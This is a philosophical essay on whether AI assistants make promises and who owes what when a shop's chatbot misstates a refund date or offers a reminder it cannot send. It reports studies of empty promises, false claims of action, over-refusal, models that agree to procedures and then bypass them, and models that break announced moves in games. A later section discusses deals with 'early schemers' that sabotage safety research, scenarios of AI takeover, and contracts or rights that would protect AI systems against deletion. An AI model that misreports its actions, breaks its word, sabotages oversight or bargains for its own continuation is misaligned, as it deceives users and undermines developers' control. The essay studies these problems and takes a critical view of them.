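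Magnus and colleagues also object that many chatbots keep nothing once the user closes the window, but a shop can store its conversations. Their points about sincerity don't carry over to promises. An apology without remorse is worth little, but a grudging promise is as binding as any other. They observe that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even groundlessly. A person who did that would be making worthless apologies, but a person who promised something to everyone who asked would have many promises to keep. Similarly, the bank's recorded apology for the delay hardly counts, but if the bank uses the same recording to tell callers it will ring back within the hour, it has promised to do so. The weaknesses of chatbot apologies therefore give much more reason to doubt that the assistant promised anything than to doubt that the shop did.

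### A make-believe conversation

Mallory thinks a customer who thanks a chatbot need not be deluded, even if there is no speaker in the chat window. People treat the output of present chatbots as speech and learn from it, although in Mallory's view it is literally meaningless on all the main theories of meaning. Some of these theories hold that words refer to things only through the right causal or social connections, others that meaning comes from a speaker's intentions, and others that it depends on conventions which the speaker follows but could have broken.

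Mallory explains this with Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is something that directs people to imagine things. A banana can be Brutus's dagger in a play, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. On this account, a chatbot's text is a prop that directs the reader to imagine a character talking to her.

Some make-believe is practical. Someone who says that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot is using the image of a boot to tell us where Crotone is. Mallory thinks we often use chatbots in this way. A person who buys tickets online through a chatbot need not believe it is human, but she goes along with the fiction to get her tickets.

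This fits the refund message fairly well if we treat it as information. By playing along with an imaginary clerk who says "by Friday", the customer may learn when the shop will pay, just as she might learn from Siri when a film starts. Magnus and colleagues object that we learn nothing about the world beyond the chatbot by pretending to receive an apology. Their objection is weaker for a refund message, if the message reflects the shop's records.

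Suppose the customer expects $600 by Friday and lets her rent go out that day. The refund arrives a week late, and her bank charges her $30. She may have pretended that a clerk was talking to her, but she believed that the shop would pay and arranged her rent accordingly. People don't do that because of events in a novel. Mallory similarly distinguishes belief from make-believe by how each interacts with a person's other attitudes, and grants that some people who deal with bots hold false beliefs instead of playing a game. Mallory's ticket buyer also pays real money and expects a real seat.

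Fictionalism therefore cannot explain who should pay the $30. A fictionalist could say that the customer trusted an unreliable instrument, as if she had budgeted with a faulty calculator, but that explains only how the message misled her.

Even people who accept fictionalism can hold companies responsible. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues agree that chatbots are fictional characters, but argue that the companies behind them have a duty to prevent harm they can reasonably foresee. An AI company can monitor conversations and change its product, whereas Goethe could not alter the copies of *The Sorrows of Young Werther* already in circulation when people linked the novel to suicides. Voinea and colleagues also call chatbots "leaky" fiction, because their chat windows look almost the same as the ones people use to message each other. Their cases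 involve suicide and violence, which are far more serious than a late refund. But the furniture shop can also monitor and change its assistant, and it wants customers to act on what they read. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, at least told its users that "everything Characters say is made up".

### Cousens's dilemma

The furniture customer knows she is writing to a machine. Cousens writes about readers who can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote an email, and thinks they have two options.

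One option is for people to count something as a promise, order or offer only when they know that a human wrote it. This preserves the traditional theories, on which a speech act requires the speaker to have an intention or the audience to recognise one. But then nobody could confidently rely on an emailed promise, even a genuine one. Another option is to treat machine-written promises as real and drop the requirement of intention, in which case humans might also be able to promise without meaning to. Cox (2025), in *University of Sydney Philosophy Seminar Series, Chris Cousens*, gives Cousens's example of why this matters. The US government had recently fired thousands of employees by email and later rehired some of them. Someone who receives such an email needs to know whether she still has a job, whoever or whatever wrote it.

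Cousens accepts that machine-written messages can be promises. He proposes that an utterance counts as a promise because of what it adds to the "conversational score", a concept he takes from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis compared conversation to baseball, where the rules and the play so far determine the score. Löhr describes the score as a kind of record or memory of who said what and when. Suppose an AI assistant writes "I will remind you", the customer replies "Thanks, then I won't set an alarm", and the assistant raises no objection. The conversation now continues on the assumption that a reminder is due. Under Cousens's proposal, the assistant's message could therefore be a promise even though nobody intended one.

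In *Tweet Acts and Quote-Tweetable Acts*, Cousens had already argued that what an utterance does can change after the speaker has finished. When people quote a tweet, words that performed one speech act can come to perform several.

The score is a better basis for promises than the hearer's interpretation alone, because it depends on what both sides have said and either side can challenge it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* gives more weight to the hearer, who responds to an intention that the system only simulates. If the hearer's response were enough to make a promise, a customer could obligate a shop by mistaking a forecast for a promise.

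However, the score may show that there is a promise without showing whose it is, because it doesn't settle who "I" refers to. The possibility of a challenge also protects the shop less than it would protect a person. If a customer coaxes the shop's AI assistant into offering her a free sofa, only the assistant could object, and she has already persuaded it to make the offer.

The dilemma is also less strict than it looks. Elizabeth's signature turned a snail's trail into a declaration, so readers of an email can ask who endorsed it instead of who composed it. If a manager reads and signs a job offer that a language model drafted, the offer is the manager's, which is consistent with requiring intention. The dilemma remains for messages that no person reads before they are sent, including nearly everything a shop's assistant writes.

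Other philosophers doubt that there is one right answer. *Rethinking Illocutionary Force in the Age of AI*, a PhilEvents listing, describes a talk arguing that machine utterances fit some theories of speech acts better than others. *Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein* argues that a model's output counts as speech in one language-game but not in another, and treats neither as more correct. This may fairly describe how people talk about chatbots, but it doesn't help a customer decide whether to ask the shop for her $30.

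### What the shop owes if nobody promised

The customer may have a claim even without a promise. Scanlon proposes several principles for people who raise expectations in others, including one about keeping promises. Another, which Lee quotes in *Scanlon's Principle M*, forbids a kind of manipulation. One person may not get another to do something by leading her to expect a return he does not intend to give, if he can foresee that she will suffer a significant loss. A shop would violate this principle if its assistant offered quick refunds to sell more sofas while the managers planned never to pay.

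Most shops have no such plan, so two of Scanlon's other principles matter more here. One requires people to take due care not to lead others into reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, when they have good reason to think that relying on those expectations would cause significant loss. The other requires anyone who has raised an expectation, intentionally or negligently, to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.

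Neither principle requires the shop to have intended or foreseen the assistant's exact words. The shop knows that customers act on what the assistant writes, and it can find out that language models offer services they cannot perform. It should therefore test the assistant before customers use it. If an employee notices on Wednesday that the refund will be late, the shop should tell the customer while she can still move her rent payment. If the shop carelessly let the assistant give the wrong date and warns her too late, it should cover the $30.

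A company that carelessly exposes someone to a loss can owe them compensation, whether or not it wrote the words that caused the loss. Van Woudenberg and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that there is nobody to turn to for compensation, not even the developer, when a chatbot produces an offensive text. Their reason is that nobody wrote the text or intended it.

This duty is weaker than a duty to keep a promise. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023), a set of course notes, explains that Scanlon's principle about promises requires a person to do what the other expects, while his other principles allow the person to warn the other that the expectation is mistaken. If the shop promised a refund by Friday, a message on Wednesday about a delay does not release it from the promise, because only the customer can do that. If the shop only misled her about the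 date, the same message may satisfy its duty, as long as it comes early enough to prevent the loss. The shop still owes her the $600 under its terms of sale.

A promise also matters when nobody would lose anything by relying on it. Scanlon imagines a man who asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have acted the same without your promise, but you still wrong him if you tell the story. Likewise, a customer who set her own alarm loses nothing when the reminder doesn't arrive. She has little to complain about if the only duty was to protect her from loss, but if someone promised her the reminder, she can still complain that it didn't come.

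The amount the shop owes can also differ. Suppose the assistant offers the customer a $100 voucher for her trouble. The shop owes her $100 if the offer was its promise, but if it was nobody's promise, the shop owes her at most what she lost by counting on the voucher, which may be nothing. The customer who coaxed the assistant into offering a free sofa has no claim to one under the duty of care, because she could not reasonably expect to get it.

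The duty of care reaches further in other respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* contrasts contractual obligations, which people choose, with duties of care, which they have without choosing. The shop cannot escape a duty of care by showing that it never authorised the reminder. A developer could also have such a duty if it supplies a model that it knows will make empty offers to people who rely on them.

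How much the customer loses by having only this protection depends on why promises bind. *The value of a promise* (1992) describes two traditional explanations, one based on the expectations a promise creates and the other on what people do because they rely on it. If reliance were the whole explanation, protection from loss would give the customer nearly everything a promise could. On Owens's account, she would still lack the authority to decide whether the reminder comes. The shop could tell her on Wednesday that it does not send reminders, and she would have no right to insist on one.

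## Whether AI systems can keep their word: what tests show

The customer wants to know whether the reminder will come, whoever promised it. It may not come because the assistant can't send it, or because the assistant can but doesn't. Researchers have tested AI systems for both problems, and the results bear on who made the promise. If the assistant has no scheduler, the shop is responsible, but an assistant that ignores a working one looks more like a promisor breaking its word.

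### Promises that nothing can carry out

If the shop's assistant has no scheduler, its promise of a reminder is what Tang and colleagues call an empty commitment. This is a promise to do something after the current turn when nothing in the AI agent's tools or settings could do it in time. A turn is everything the software does between receiving a message and waiting for the next one. Engineers can therefore check Searle's later requirement, that the promiser be able to do what it promises, as soon as the assistant replies, by comparing the reply with a list of what the system can do.

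A promise can be empty for three reasons. In a capability failure, the assistant has no tool for the act, as when an assistant without email offers to email a receipt. In a temporal failure, the act is due when the software won't be running and nothing can start it. In an agentive failure, another person must act and the assistant can't pass the task on.

Having the right tool is not enough either. A promise is "unanchored" if the assistant could use a tool to make it good but doesn't do so in the same turn. The assistant may also write "Done! Reminder set" when it has set nothing, which is a false claim of action. Applied to the furniture shop's reminder, the labels come out as follows:

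| What the assistant does | Without a scheduling tool | With a scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "I will remind you the day before" and uses no tool | Empty (temporal failure) | Unanchored |
| Writes the same and schedules the message | Not possible | Anchored |
| Writes "Your reminder is set" and uses no tool | False claim | False claim |
| Writes "I can't send reminders, so please set an alarm" | Deferral (an honest refusal) | Over-refusal |
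| Only asks "What time on Thursday?" | Other | Other |

Small changes in wording change whether a promise is empty. "I will email you on Thursday" is empty if the assistant has no email tool, even if it has a scheduler. "A colleague will remind you" is empty unless the assistant files a ticket with the shop's staff. A tool for storing notes between conversations doesn't help with the reminder, because a note cannot start the software on Thursday.

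Each reply gets a single label, and any failure overrides a success. If the assistant starts the refund through a payment tool and then offers a reminder it cannot send, the whole reply counts as empty. The labels can also be too generous, because Tang and colleagues check only that the assistant used a suitable tool. A reminder it mistakenly scheduled for Saturday would still count as anchored.

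### How often models make empty promises

Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They tested models in five set-ups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and a document search. The other three each added one item to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a ticket system for passing tasks to human staff. The researchers ran each set-up with and without a short paragraph stating when the model would run and what it would remember. They also varied the model's role between a general assistant and a customer-support agent for a fictional utility company, for a total of 20 conditions.

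Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3 each answered every request once in every condition, giving 23,440 responses in total. These four models are fairly small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters each, and anyone can download their weights. GPT-6.1 Sol, a far more capable model from OpenAI, answered the same requests in a separate run.

As general assistants with no tools and no information about their situation, the four small models made an empty promise in 37.2% of their responses and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. Qwen3.5 had the lowest failure rate of the four, at 35.5%, and Ministral 3 had the highest, at 59.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, and it made no false claim of action in any of its 5,860 responses. It usually told the user that it couldn't do what she asked, or explained how she could do it herself. This shows that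 a model can avoid making empty promises even when it has no scheduler to carry them out.

Each tool removed only the failures it was suited to. Adding a scheduler to the basic tools cut the small models' failure rate from 32.8% to 14.8%, but the models still offered to send emails they could not send. With a memory tool, they falsely claimed in 10.4% of responses to have saved something.

Llama 3.1 failed in half its responses without tools, but it used the scheduler most when it had one. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 were more careful without tools but sometimes refused to set reminders they could have set. So a shop cannot judge a model's reliability from its caution alone.

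The customer-support role is closest to the furniture shop. Models in this role failed less often, in 30.6% of responses without tools and 18.3% with the basic tools. However, 27.3% of the promises they made without tools were empty ones that a colleague or a team would act, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. Tang and colleagues observe that giving a model the role of speaking for an organisation leads it to make promises on the organisation's behalf. This gives some support to the view that a shop's assistant speaks for the shop, since its sentences read that way. But a model can write "our team will call you" whether or not anyone has authorised it to commit the team.

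These percentages do not measure how often an ordinary chat contains an empty promise, because every request in the test asks for something to happen later. The researchers also wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and these produced more failures than the rest. Averaged over both roles, the small models without tools failed on 51.7% of the templated requests, 26.2% of those taken from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from customer-support data.

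Empty promises appear to be rare in ordinary conversations. Tang and colleagues searched about 49,000 replies that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to the public in 2023 and 2024, and their software flagged 2.7 empty promises per thousand replies. People who checked 49 of the flagged cases confirmed only seven, which suggests a true rate nearer 0.4 per thousand. Most of the false alarms were promises inside stories or letters that users had asked for. Few of those users wanted anything done later. The furniture shop's assistant offered its reminder without being asked, and such offers are probably much rarer than the headline figure suggests.

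### Three ways to prevent empty promises

The simplest remedy tells the model facts about its situation, for example that it runs only when the user writes. A stricter remedy adds instructions, which Tang and colleagues call a capability card, telling the model to use the right tool at once or say plainly that it can't help. The third remedy checks each reply and has the model rewrite any that fail the check. The table shows the effect of each remedy, in percentage points, on the small models in the general-assistant role.

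| Remedy | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with scheduler | Change in over-refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts helped only when the model had no way to act later. The capability card also removed most failures in that setting, but it made models refuse to set many reminders that they could have set. Rewriting added fewer over-refusals than the card when models had a scheduler, but it raised the over-refusal rate by 5.0 points when they had a memory tool.

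Another limit of rewriting is that it changes only the text of a reply, not the assistant's use of tools. If the shop's assistant promises a reminder but doesn't use its scheduler, the customer will learn from the rewritten message not to expect one. She can then set an alarm, but she still doesn't get the service the shop paid for.

Unanchored promises of this kind were fairly uncommon. With a scheduler, the small models left 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool unanchored, excluding replies that mainly asked a question. GPT-6.1 Sol left 1.2%. Tang and colleagues write that such promises remain in every model, but the evidence is weak because Gemma 4 made none with a scheduler and the margin of error for GPT-6.1 Sol includes zero.

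The labels come mostly from another AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which picked out the promises and judged the replies. Fixed rules decided which promises were feasible. To test this system, two people labelled 300 responses. Their agreement with each other scored 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, and the automatic labels scored 0.70 against theirs. The system caught 92% of the failures the people found, but they disagreed with 31% of the failures it flagged, often because they read what it had labelled an "empty promise" as an honest refusal or a question. Even if every such flag is wrong, the small models' failure rate is at least 31.5%.

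The comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol is less reliable, because that model judged its own replies and ran with different settings. Lenient judging could explain part of the gap, but probably not a tenfold difference. The figures for rewriting may also overstate how well it works, because the same system chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results.

### Remembering to act at the right time

If the shop installs a reminder tool, ordinary software can send the message on Thursday and the model has nothing more to do. But an assistant that says "I'll tell you if your refund is delayed" has to keep checking the payment, notice the delay and write to the customer, perhaps while it deals with other people. Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment.

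*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test of this ability for AI agents. An agent works through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it must choose an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee or toasting bread, and decide whether any of its pending tasks is due. Of the 81 scored tasks, some fall due at a set time and others when something happens, such as an appointment becoming free. The agent learns of some events only if it checks the right source, such as its email. Some tasks change or lapse during the week, and the list of possible actions includes decoys.

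An agent could score well by doing everything all the time, so the score also penalises actions that are not due:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due tasks the agent performs, FP the number of actions it takes when they are not due, and FN the number of due tasks it misses. An agent that performs 60 of the 81 due tasks and takes 20 actions that are not due scores 120/161, or about 75%.

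Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight arrangements. With no special help, the models averaged 60.0%. Keeping a written to-do list raised the average to 62.8%, and letting the agent switch on periodic prompts to check for changes raised it to 65.1%. GPT-5.4 did best with those prompts, at 79.1%. (The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as GPT-5.4's score, but the detailed results show that this is the average for all eight models.)

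More checking did not reliably help. When the researchers prompted the models every 30 minutes, the eight models together took 489 wrong actions, up from 199. A coordinator with three helper agents checked for changes far more often than any single agent, but its average score was only 45.2%.

The tasks most like the shop's reminder were among the hardest. No arrangement completed more than half of the tasks that the agent learned of on one day and had to perform on another, although there were only seven such tasks. Success was also below half on tasks that had changed since the agent first heard of them, as the shop's reminder would have to if the customer's refund moved from Friday to Monday.

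These scores probably understate what newer models can do, since GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-6.1 Sol. Better software around the model also helps. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores each intention with the evidence for it and a cue for when to act, and reports that this system does better than existing memory systems on delayed tasks.

Models can lose track of an instruction even within one reply. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave three models formatting instructions, such as ending with a particular phrase, together with another task. Across more than 8,000 prompts, the extra task reduced compliance by 2 to 21%, and compliance fell most for instructions about how to end the reply. These lapses look more like forgetting than bad faith, since the model gains nothing by leaving out a closing phrase.

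### Agreeing to an instruction and breaking it at once

Forgetting is a less plausible explanation when a model makes a promise and breaks it in the same turn. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an assistant to open each of fifty files individually. The assistant agrees, then processes them all with a single command. Shin compared what models wrote with logs of what they did in 2,031 sessions across thirteen experiments.

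In the basic experiment, six models had to review fifty files and could read them one by one or all together. Under the default wording, no model read any file individually in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, agreed to the one-by-one procedure in all ten of its sessions but bypassed it every time.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because the default wording was only "check these files". When the models were explicitly told not to read the files in a batch, four of the six read 90 to 100% of them individually, though GPT-4o still read none that way. In another experiment, a single correction during the session made models comply in all 30 default cases. Taking away the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 74.7%. The models are also several generations old, and each combination of model and wording had only ten runs.

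When instructed to, models recorded reasons for their decisions 97% of the time but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. They had no batch tool in the masking task, so the temptation of a shortcut tool cannot fully explain the failures.

Shin attributes the gap between models' words and deeds to training. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies, and a rater who sees only the text cannot tell whether the model followed the procedure. The user cares about what the model does, but if the reward depends only on the text, two versions of a model that write the same text get the same reward, even if only one does what it wrote. Shin presents this as a proof that such training makes the gap inevitable.

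The mathematics shows only that this kind of training rewards a model that keeps its word and one that doesn't equally. To conclude that models will break their word, Shin has to add that the shortcut is easier for the model, which is plausible for reading files but is an assumption about each task. Developers can also reward models for what they do as well as what they write, and Shin accepts that the argument would not apply then. Still, the risk is real for the furniture shop, because a rater may well prefer the reply that offers a reminder and will never see whether the reminder arrived.

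The customer cannot see this in the chat window either. Shin asked nine people to judge from the text alone whether models had followed instructions, and the majority correctly identified none of the 15 sessions in which the models had. Asking the assistant whether it means what it says is no more reliable. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models expressed a strong commitment to following their rules in every run, then broke those rules under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2% of runs. The strength of the commitment did not predict which runs those would be.

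### Breaking a promise when it pays

Shi and colleagues gave models a reason to break their word, using six games that economists study. In each game, players announce a move and then privately choose one. In one game, three players each start with five tokens and may put any number into a shared pool, which grows by half before the players split it equally. If all three announce that they will contribute everything and do so, each ends with 7.5 tokens. A player who breaks that promise and contributes nothing ends with 10, while the others get 5 each.

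Nine models played games in groups of three to five, and on average they departed from their announced move in 56.6% of cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 29.4% for the smaller of two Qwen3 models to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. When a model could gain by departing from its announced move without hurting the group, it did so 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 38.4% when its gain would come at the group's expense. This may mean that the prospect of harming others restrained the models somewhat, but the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so differences between the games could also explain the gap.

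The experiment also has a serious weakness as a test of promising. Shi and colleagues assigned each announcement and told the model that it had made it. On Austin's view, whoever promises must utter the words, so these models had promised nothing. The researchers also instructed the model to maximise its payout and set no penalty for breaking an announcement, so a model that changed its move was following its instructions.

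Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too. This is doubtful, since people often feel less bound by promises that someone else wrote for them. But models also failed to keep most of their own promises in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), which followed models running simulated businesses. They kept only about a third of the 525 promises checked, all of which were to send money or goods to another party. They kept 56.9% of the promises in emails that the researchers had classed as misaligned, but only 31.5% of those in neutral emails. If models broke their word mainly to cheat, one would expect the opposite. The models may have lost track of many of the neutral promises as the simulation went on, though the counts don't distinguish forgotten promises from deliberately broken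 ones.

Results also vary with the game. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), which repeated similar games for ten rounds, a Llama model broke 98.4% of its commitments in one game and 10.1% in another. In the shared-pool game, a Claude model broke all its commitments in the first round and 8% in the last. It may have become more faithful, or it may have started announcing only what it was going to do anyway. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports much higher rates of promise-keeping in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between people and AI opponents who could exchange messages. Players honoured promises to cooperate in 94 to 98% of cases, but carried out threats to punish in only half.

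A single promise-breaking rate for "AI systems" would therefore mean very little. The furniture shop would learn more by testing its own assistant with the same instructions and tools it will have when serving customers.

### Whose failure it is

The results on empty promises support the view that a machine's words trace back to a company. The shop decides whether its assistant has a scheduler, so a promise that is empty one day can become feasible the next if an engineer installs one. The model makes the offer, and the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and the small models suggests that the developer's training matters here. But the shop also chose the model, and it could have found the problem before any customer did, because it can check for an empty promise without waiting to see whether the promise is kept.

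When the assistant could have kept its promise, there is a better case for treating the failure as its own. Nobody at the shop stops it from using the scheduler, and two assistants with the same tools may behave differently. Training may explain the difference, but that doesn't settle whose failure it is. Upbringing may explain why one person keeps her word and another doesn't, and we still say that the unreliable person broke her promise. It is harder to attribute the failure to the system when a company's choices explain it more directly. For example, if a model ignores a promise after being instructed to maximise its payout, that is weak evidence of a faithless character.

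Even a clear failure to act shows only that the system broke a promise in Burgess's technical sense, not that it owed the act to anyone. If the system recognised who could release it from the promise, that would be better evidence of an obligation.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in simulated workplace chats with several participants. Smaller models often kept working on a promise after the person they had made it to released them. Larger models, and those that reason at length before answering, instead dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all of them also resumed a cancelled promise when a bystander told them to. In the furniture shop, an assistant that obeyed the wrong person in this way might cancel one customer's reminder because another customer asked it to.

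These models could follow through on a task without keeping track of whom they owed it to. Telling them who may release them from a promise stopped them from deferring to the wrong people. To stop reviving cancelled promises, they also needed a record of each promise's current state, which an agent could keep for itself. Shops already help new clerks in much the same way, by telling them who may cancel an order and recording cancellations.

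## Promises an AI system makes to its own developer

A developer can also ask its model for a promise. Suppose the developer of the model behind the furniture shop's assistant learns that the model keeps offering reminders it can't send. The developer's engineers ask the model to report every such offer from now on, and it answers, "I promise to report them all."

The view that a company speaks through its machine has difficulty explaining a promise the machine makes to its own developer. The shop plays no part in the exchange, so the only possible principal is the developer, which would then be promising something to itself and could release itself whenever it liked. People do say that they have promised themselves to stop smoking, and one department of a company may give its word to another. But the engineers want to know what the model will do, not to get a resolution from their own company.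 They have to ask because they did not learn this by building the model.

Either the model is the promisor or there is no promise. A defender of the proxy view can say there is no promise and treat the model's answer as a test result, like the reading on a pressure gauge. That is consistent, but the view then covers only what machines tell outsiders. Burgess's theory avoids this limit because it counts the model's announcement of its own behaviour as a promise, but a promise in this technical sense gives the developer no claim.

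Some researchers want to use agreements of this kind when the stakes are much higher. They expect some AI systems to be misaligned, meaning the systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend, and they think bargaining with such systems could be safer than relying on control alone.

### Paying an early system to cooperate

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, is about misaligned systems that secretly work against their developers. In its hypothetical scenario, a model in March 2028 quietly sabotages safety research but is too weak to seize power. The company never finds out, and in December it deploys a more capable misaligned model. An AI takeover follows. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris suggest that a deal with the earlier model could have prevented this.

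The earlier model would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report any security holes it had found. In return, the company would give money to a foundation that served the model's interests, perhaps by buying it computing time or supporting a cause it favoured. Redwood Research has in mind systems with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system has poor alternatives to a deal, because more capable models will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals or have any reason to reward it for helping them.

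Most of the money would stay in escrow, possibly for years. Investigators with better tools for interpreting the model's internals could then search the stored records for sabotage, and the model's payment would depend on what they found. A foundation's trustees would control the money to make sure the company kept its promise, and they would have a legal duty to represent the model, as far as the law allows such a duty. The model would then have to trust the foundation more than the company.

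This reverses the proxy view, because the trustees would be people making contracts on a machine's behalf. The company would also owe the money to a foundation rather than to its own software.

The model needs some record of what it agreed to. Redwood Research suggests adding a summary of the deal to later prompts or training the model on documents about it. Even with such a record, one copy's agreement may be a poor guide to the rest. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that copies with different prompts can have very different goals.

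The model would also have reasons to doubt the offer. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, developers can already implant plausible false beliefs by training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents, so the model might suspect that the deal is only a test. Even if the money reached an account, the company or someone else could take it back. The post therefore favours deals that the company completes quickly, with payments it cannot reverse.

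The usefulness of a model's promise to its developer also depends on what it promises. One copy can supply evidence of misalignment in a single conversation, and the company can usually check it at once. But a promise not to attempt a takeover is of little use unless nearly every copy in a position to do harm keeps it for a long time. The company would also struggle to tell a model that had given up the idea from one that was waiting for a better opportunity.

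### Giving AI systems the right to make contracts

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would rely on courts instead. They consider systems that match or exceed people at most economically valuable work. Under present law, a company owns its AI system, may delete it and may go back on any bargain with it. They argue that this gives both humans and AI systems a reason to attack first. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

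A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans could credibly promise not to delete AI systems. Humans would have a reason to break that promise whenever they preferred to delete a system, so the systems would expect them to break it eventually.

They propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongful damage, all of which companies already have. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and if either side failed to deliver, a court could make that side pay. Property rights would stop the system's owner from seizing what it earned. They would also give a court something to take if the system broke a contract, whereas the furniture shop's assistant owns nothing a court could take. The right to sue for damage matters because an offer to the system from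 someone who is free to destroy it is more like a threat.

### When keeping a deal pays

Repeated dealings can sometimes hold parties to their promises without a court. Suppose the model reports its faulty offers every month and the developer gives it computing time in return. The table uses Salib and Goldstein's payoffs for a single trade without courts and lists the model's payoff first.

| | Developer keeps the deal | Developer breaks it |
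|---|---|---|
| Model keeps the deal | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Model breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they deal only once, each side does better by breaking the deal, and both end up with 1. Now suppose that they deal every month and that any breach ends cooperation for good. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a side gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. It is lower if the side is impatient or thinks the arrangement may end. The two options are then worth:

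Keep the deal: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Break it now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the deal is at least as good as breaking it when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, keeping it is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14. At δ = 0.3, keeping it is worth about 4.3 and breaking it about 5.4.

This shows only that cooperation can last once both sides expect it. If each expects the other to cheat, both will cheat from the start. The number of months must also be uncertain. If both sides knew the tenth month was the last, neither would have a reason to keep the deal that month. Neither could then lose anything by breaking it in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

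The result also depends on how well each side does without the other. If d is what a side gets each month after cooperation ends, which was 1 above, the required discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − d). If d rises to 2, the required factor is about 0.67. If d reaches 3, the side gets as much alone as it did from the deal, and it gains by breaking the deal however patient it is. A model could reach that point by acquiring its own computing power. A developer could reach it by training a better model, which would leave it little reason to keep paying the old one.

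Salib and Goldstein apply similar reasoning to their larger conflict. If an attack yields 5,000 once and trade yields 3 a round, trade overtakes the attack after 1,667 rounds. They leave out discounting and write that it would generally just increase the number of rounds needed. That holds only if discounting is very slight. At δ = 0.99 per round, even an endless series of trades is worth only 300, and trade can match 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. That threshold is easier to meet if rounds are short. With daily trades, a side could discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still prefer to trade.

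Salib and Goldstein also argue that AI systems may need people for longer than one would expect. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI system that was short of computing power might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better. But if it was short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the energy. They accept that a powerful enough system would have no reason to cooperate.

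*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that the prospect of an AI system gaining independence and bargaining power can lead humans to end cooperation early, and that they halt the system in the cases where it would gain the most. Both sides lose when this happens, and a credible promise from the system would prevent it.

### Whether a superintelligence would keep an earlier deal

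In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a young AI system that humanity could still shut down. The system promises that if people let it grow into a superintelligence, it will use a large share of the universe's resources to build a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should refuse, because the system would not keep its promise.

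A superintelligent system probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. Humans often keep their word even when they could safely break it. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to an evolutionary shortcut, because a general dislike of cheating could evolve more easily than an instinct that worked only when someone's reputation was at stake. They doubt that training would produce the same shortcut. The system would also have no practical reason to keep its promise, because nobody could punish it for breaking one.

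They add that the bargain would fail even if the system could commit itself, because people could not tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. They compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth the price, but a buyer who can't tell working cars from broken ones has no good reason to believe the salesman. The system could offer tools for inspecting its mind, but people would have to take its word that the tools worked.

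Yudkowsky and Soares's practical argument is the repeated game with a high value of d, and it is hard to fault if the system is as powerful as they suppose. Their argument about honour is more speculative. Developers train models on human writing and can reward them for keeping agreements, which evolution never did directly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such training might give a weaker system honourable habits, but they expect those habits to fail as the system becomes superintelligent. They offer no experiment that tests this.

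Their argument also leaves much of Redwood Research's proposal unaffected, because the timing is different. In the bargain they reject, people give up their power first and rely on the system to do its part later. In Redwood Research's deal, the model does most of its part while it is still weak and people do theirs later, so the human promise is the one that has to hold through a great change in power.

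### Inspection, third parties and reputation

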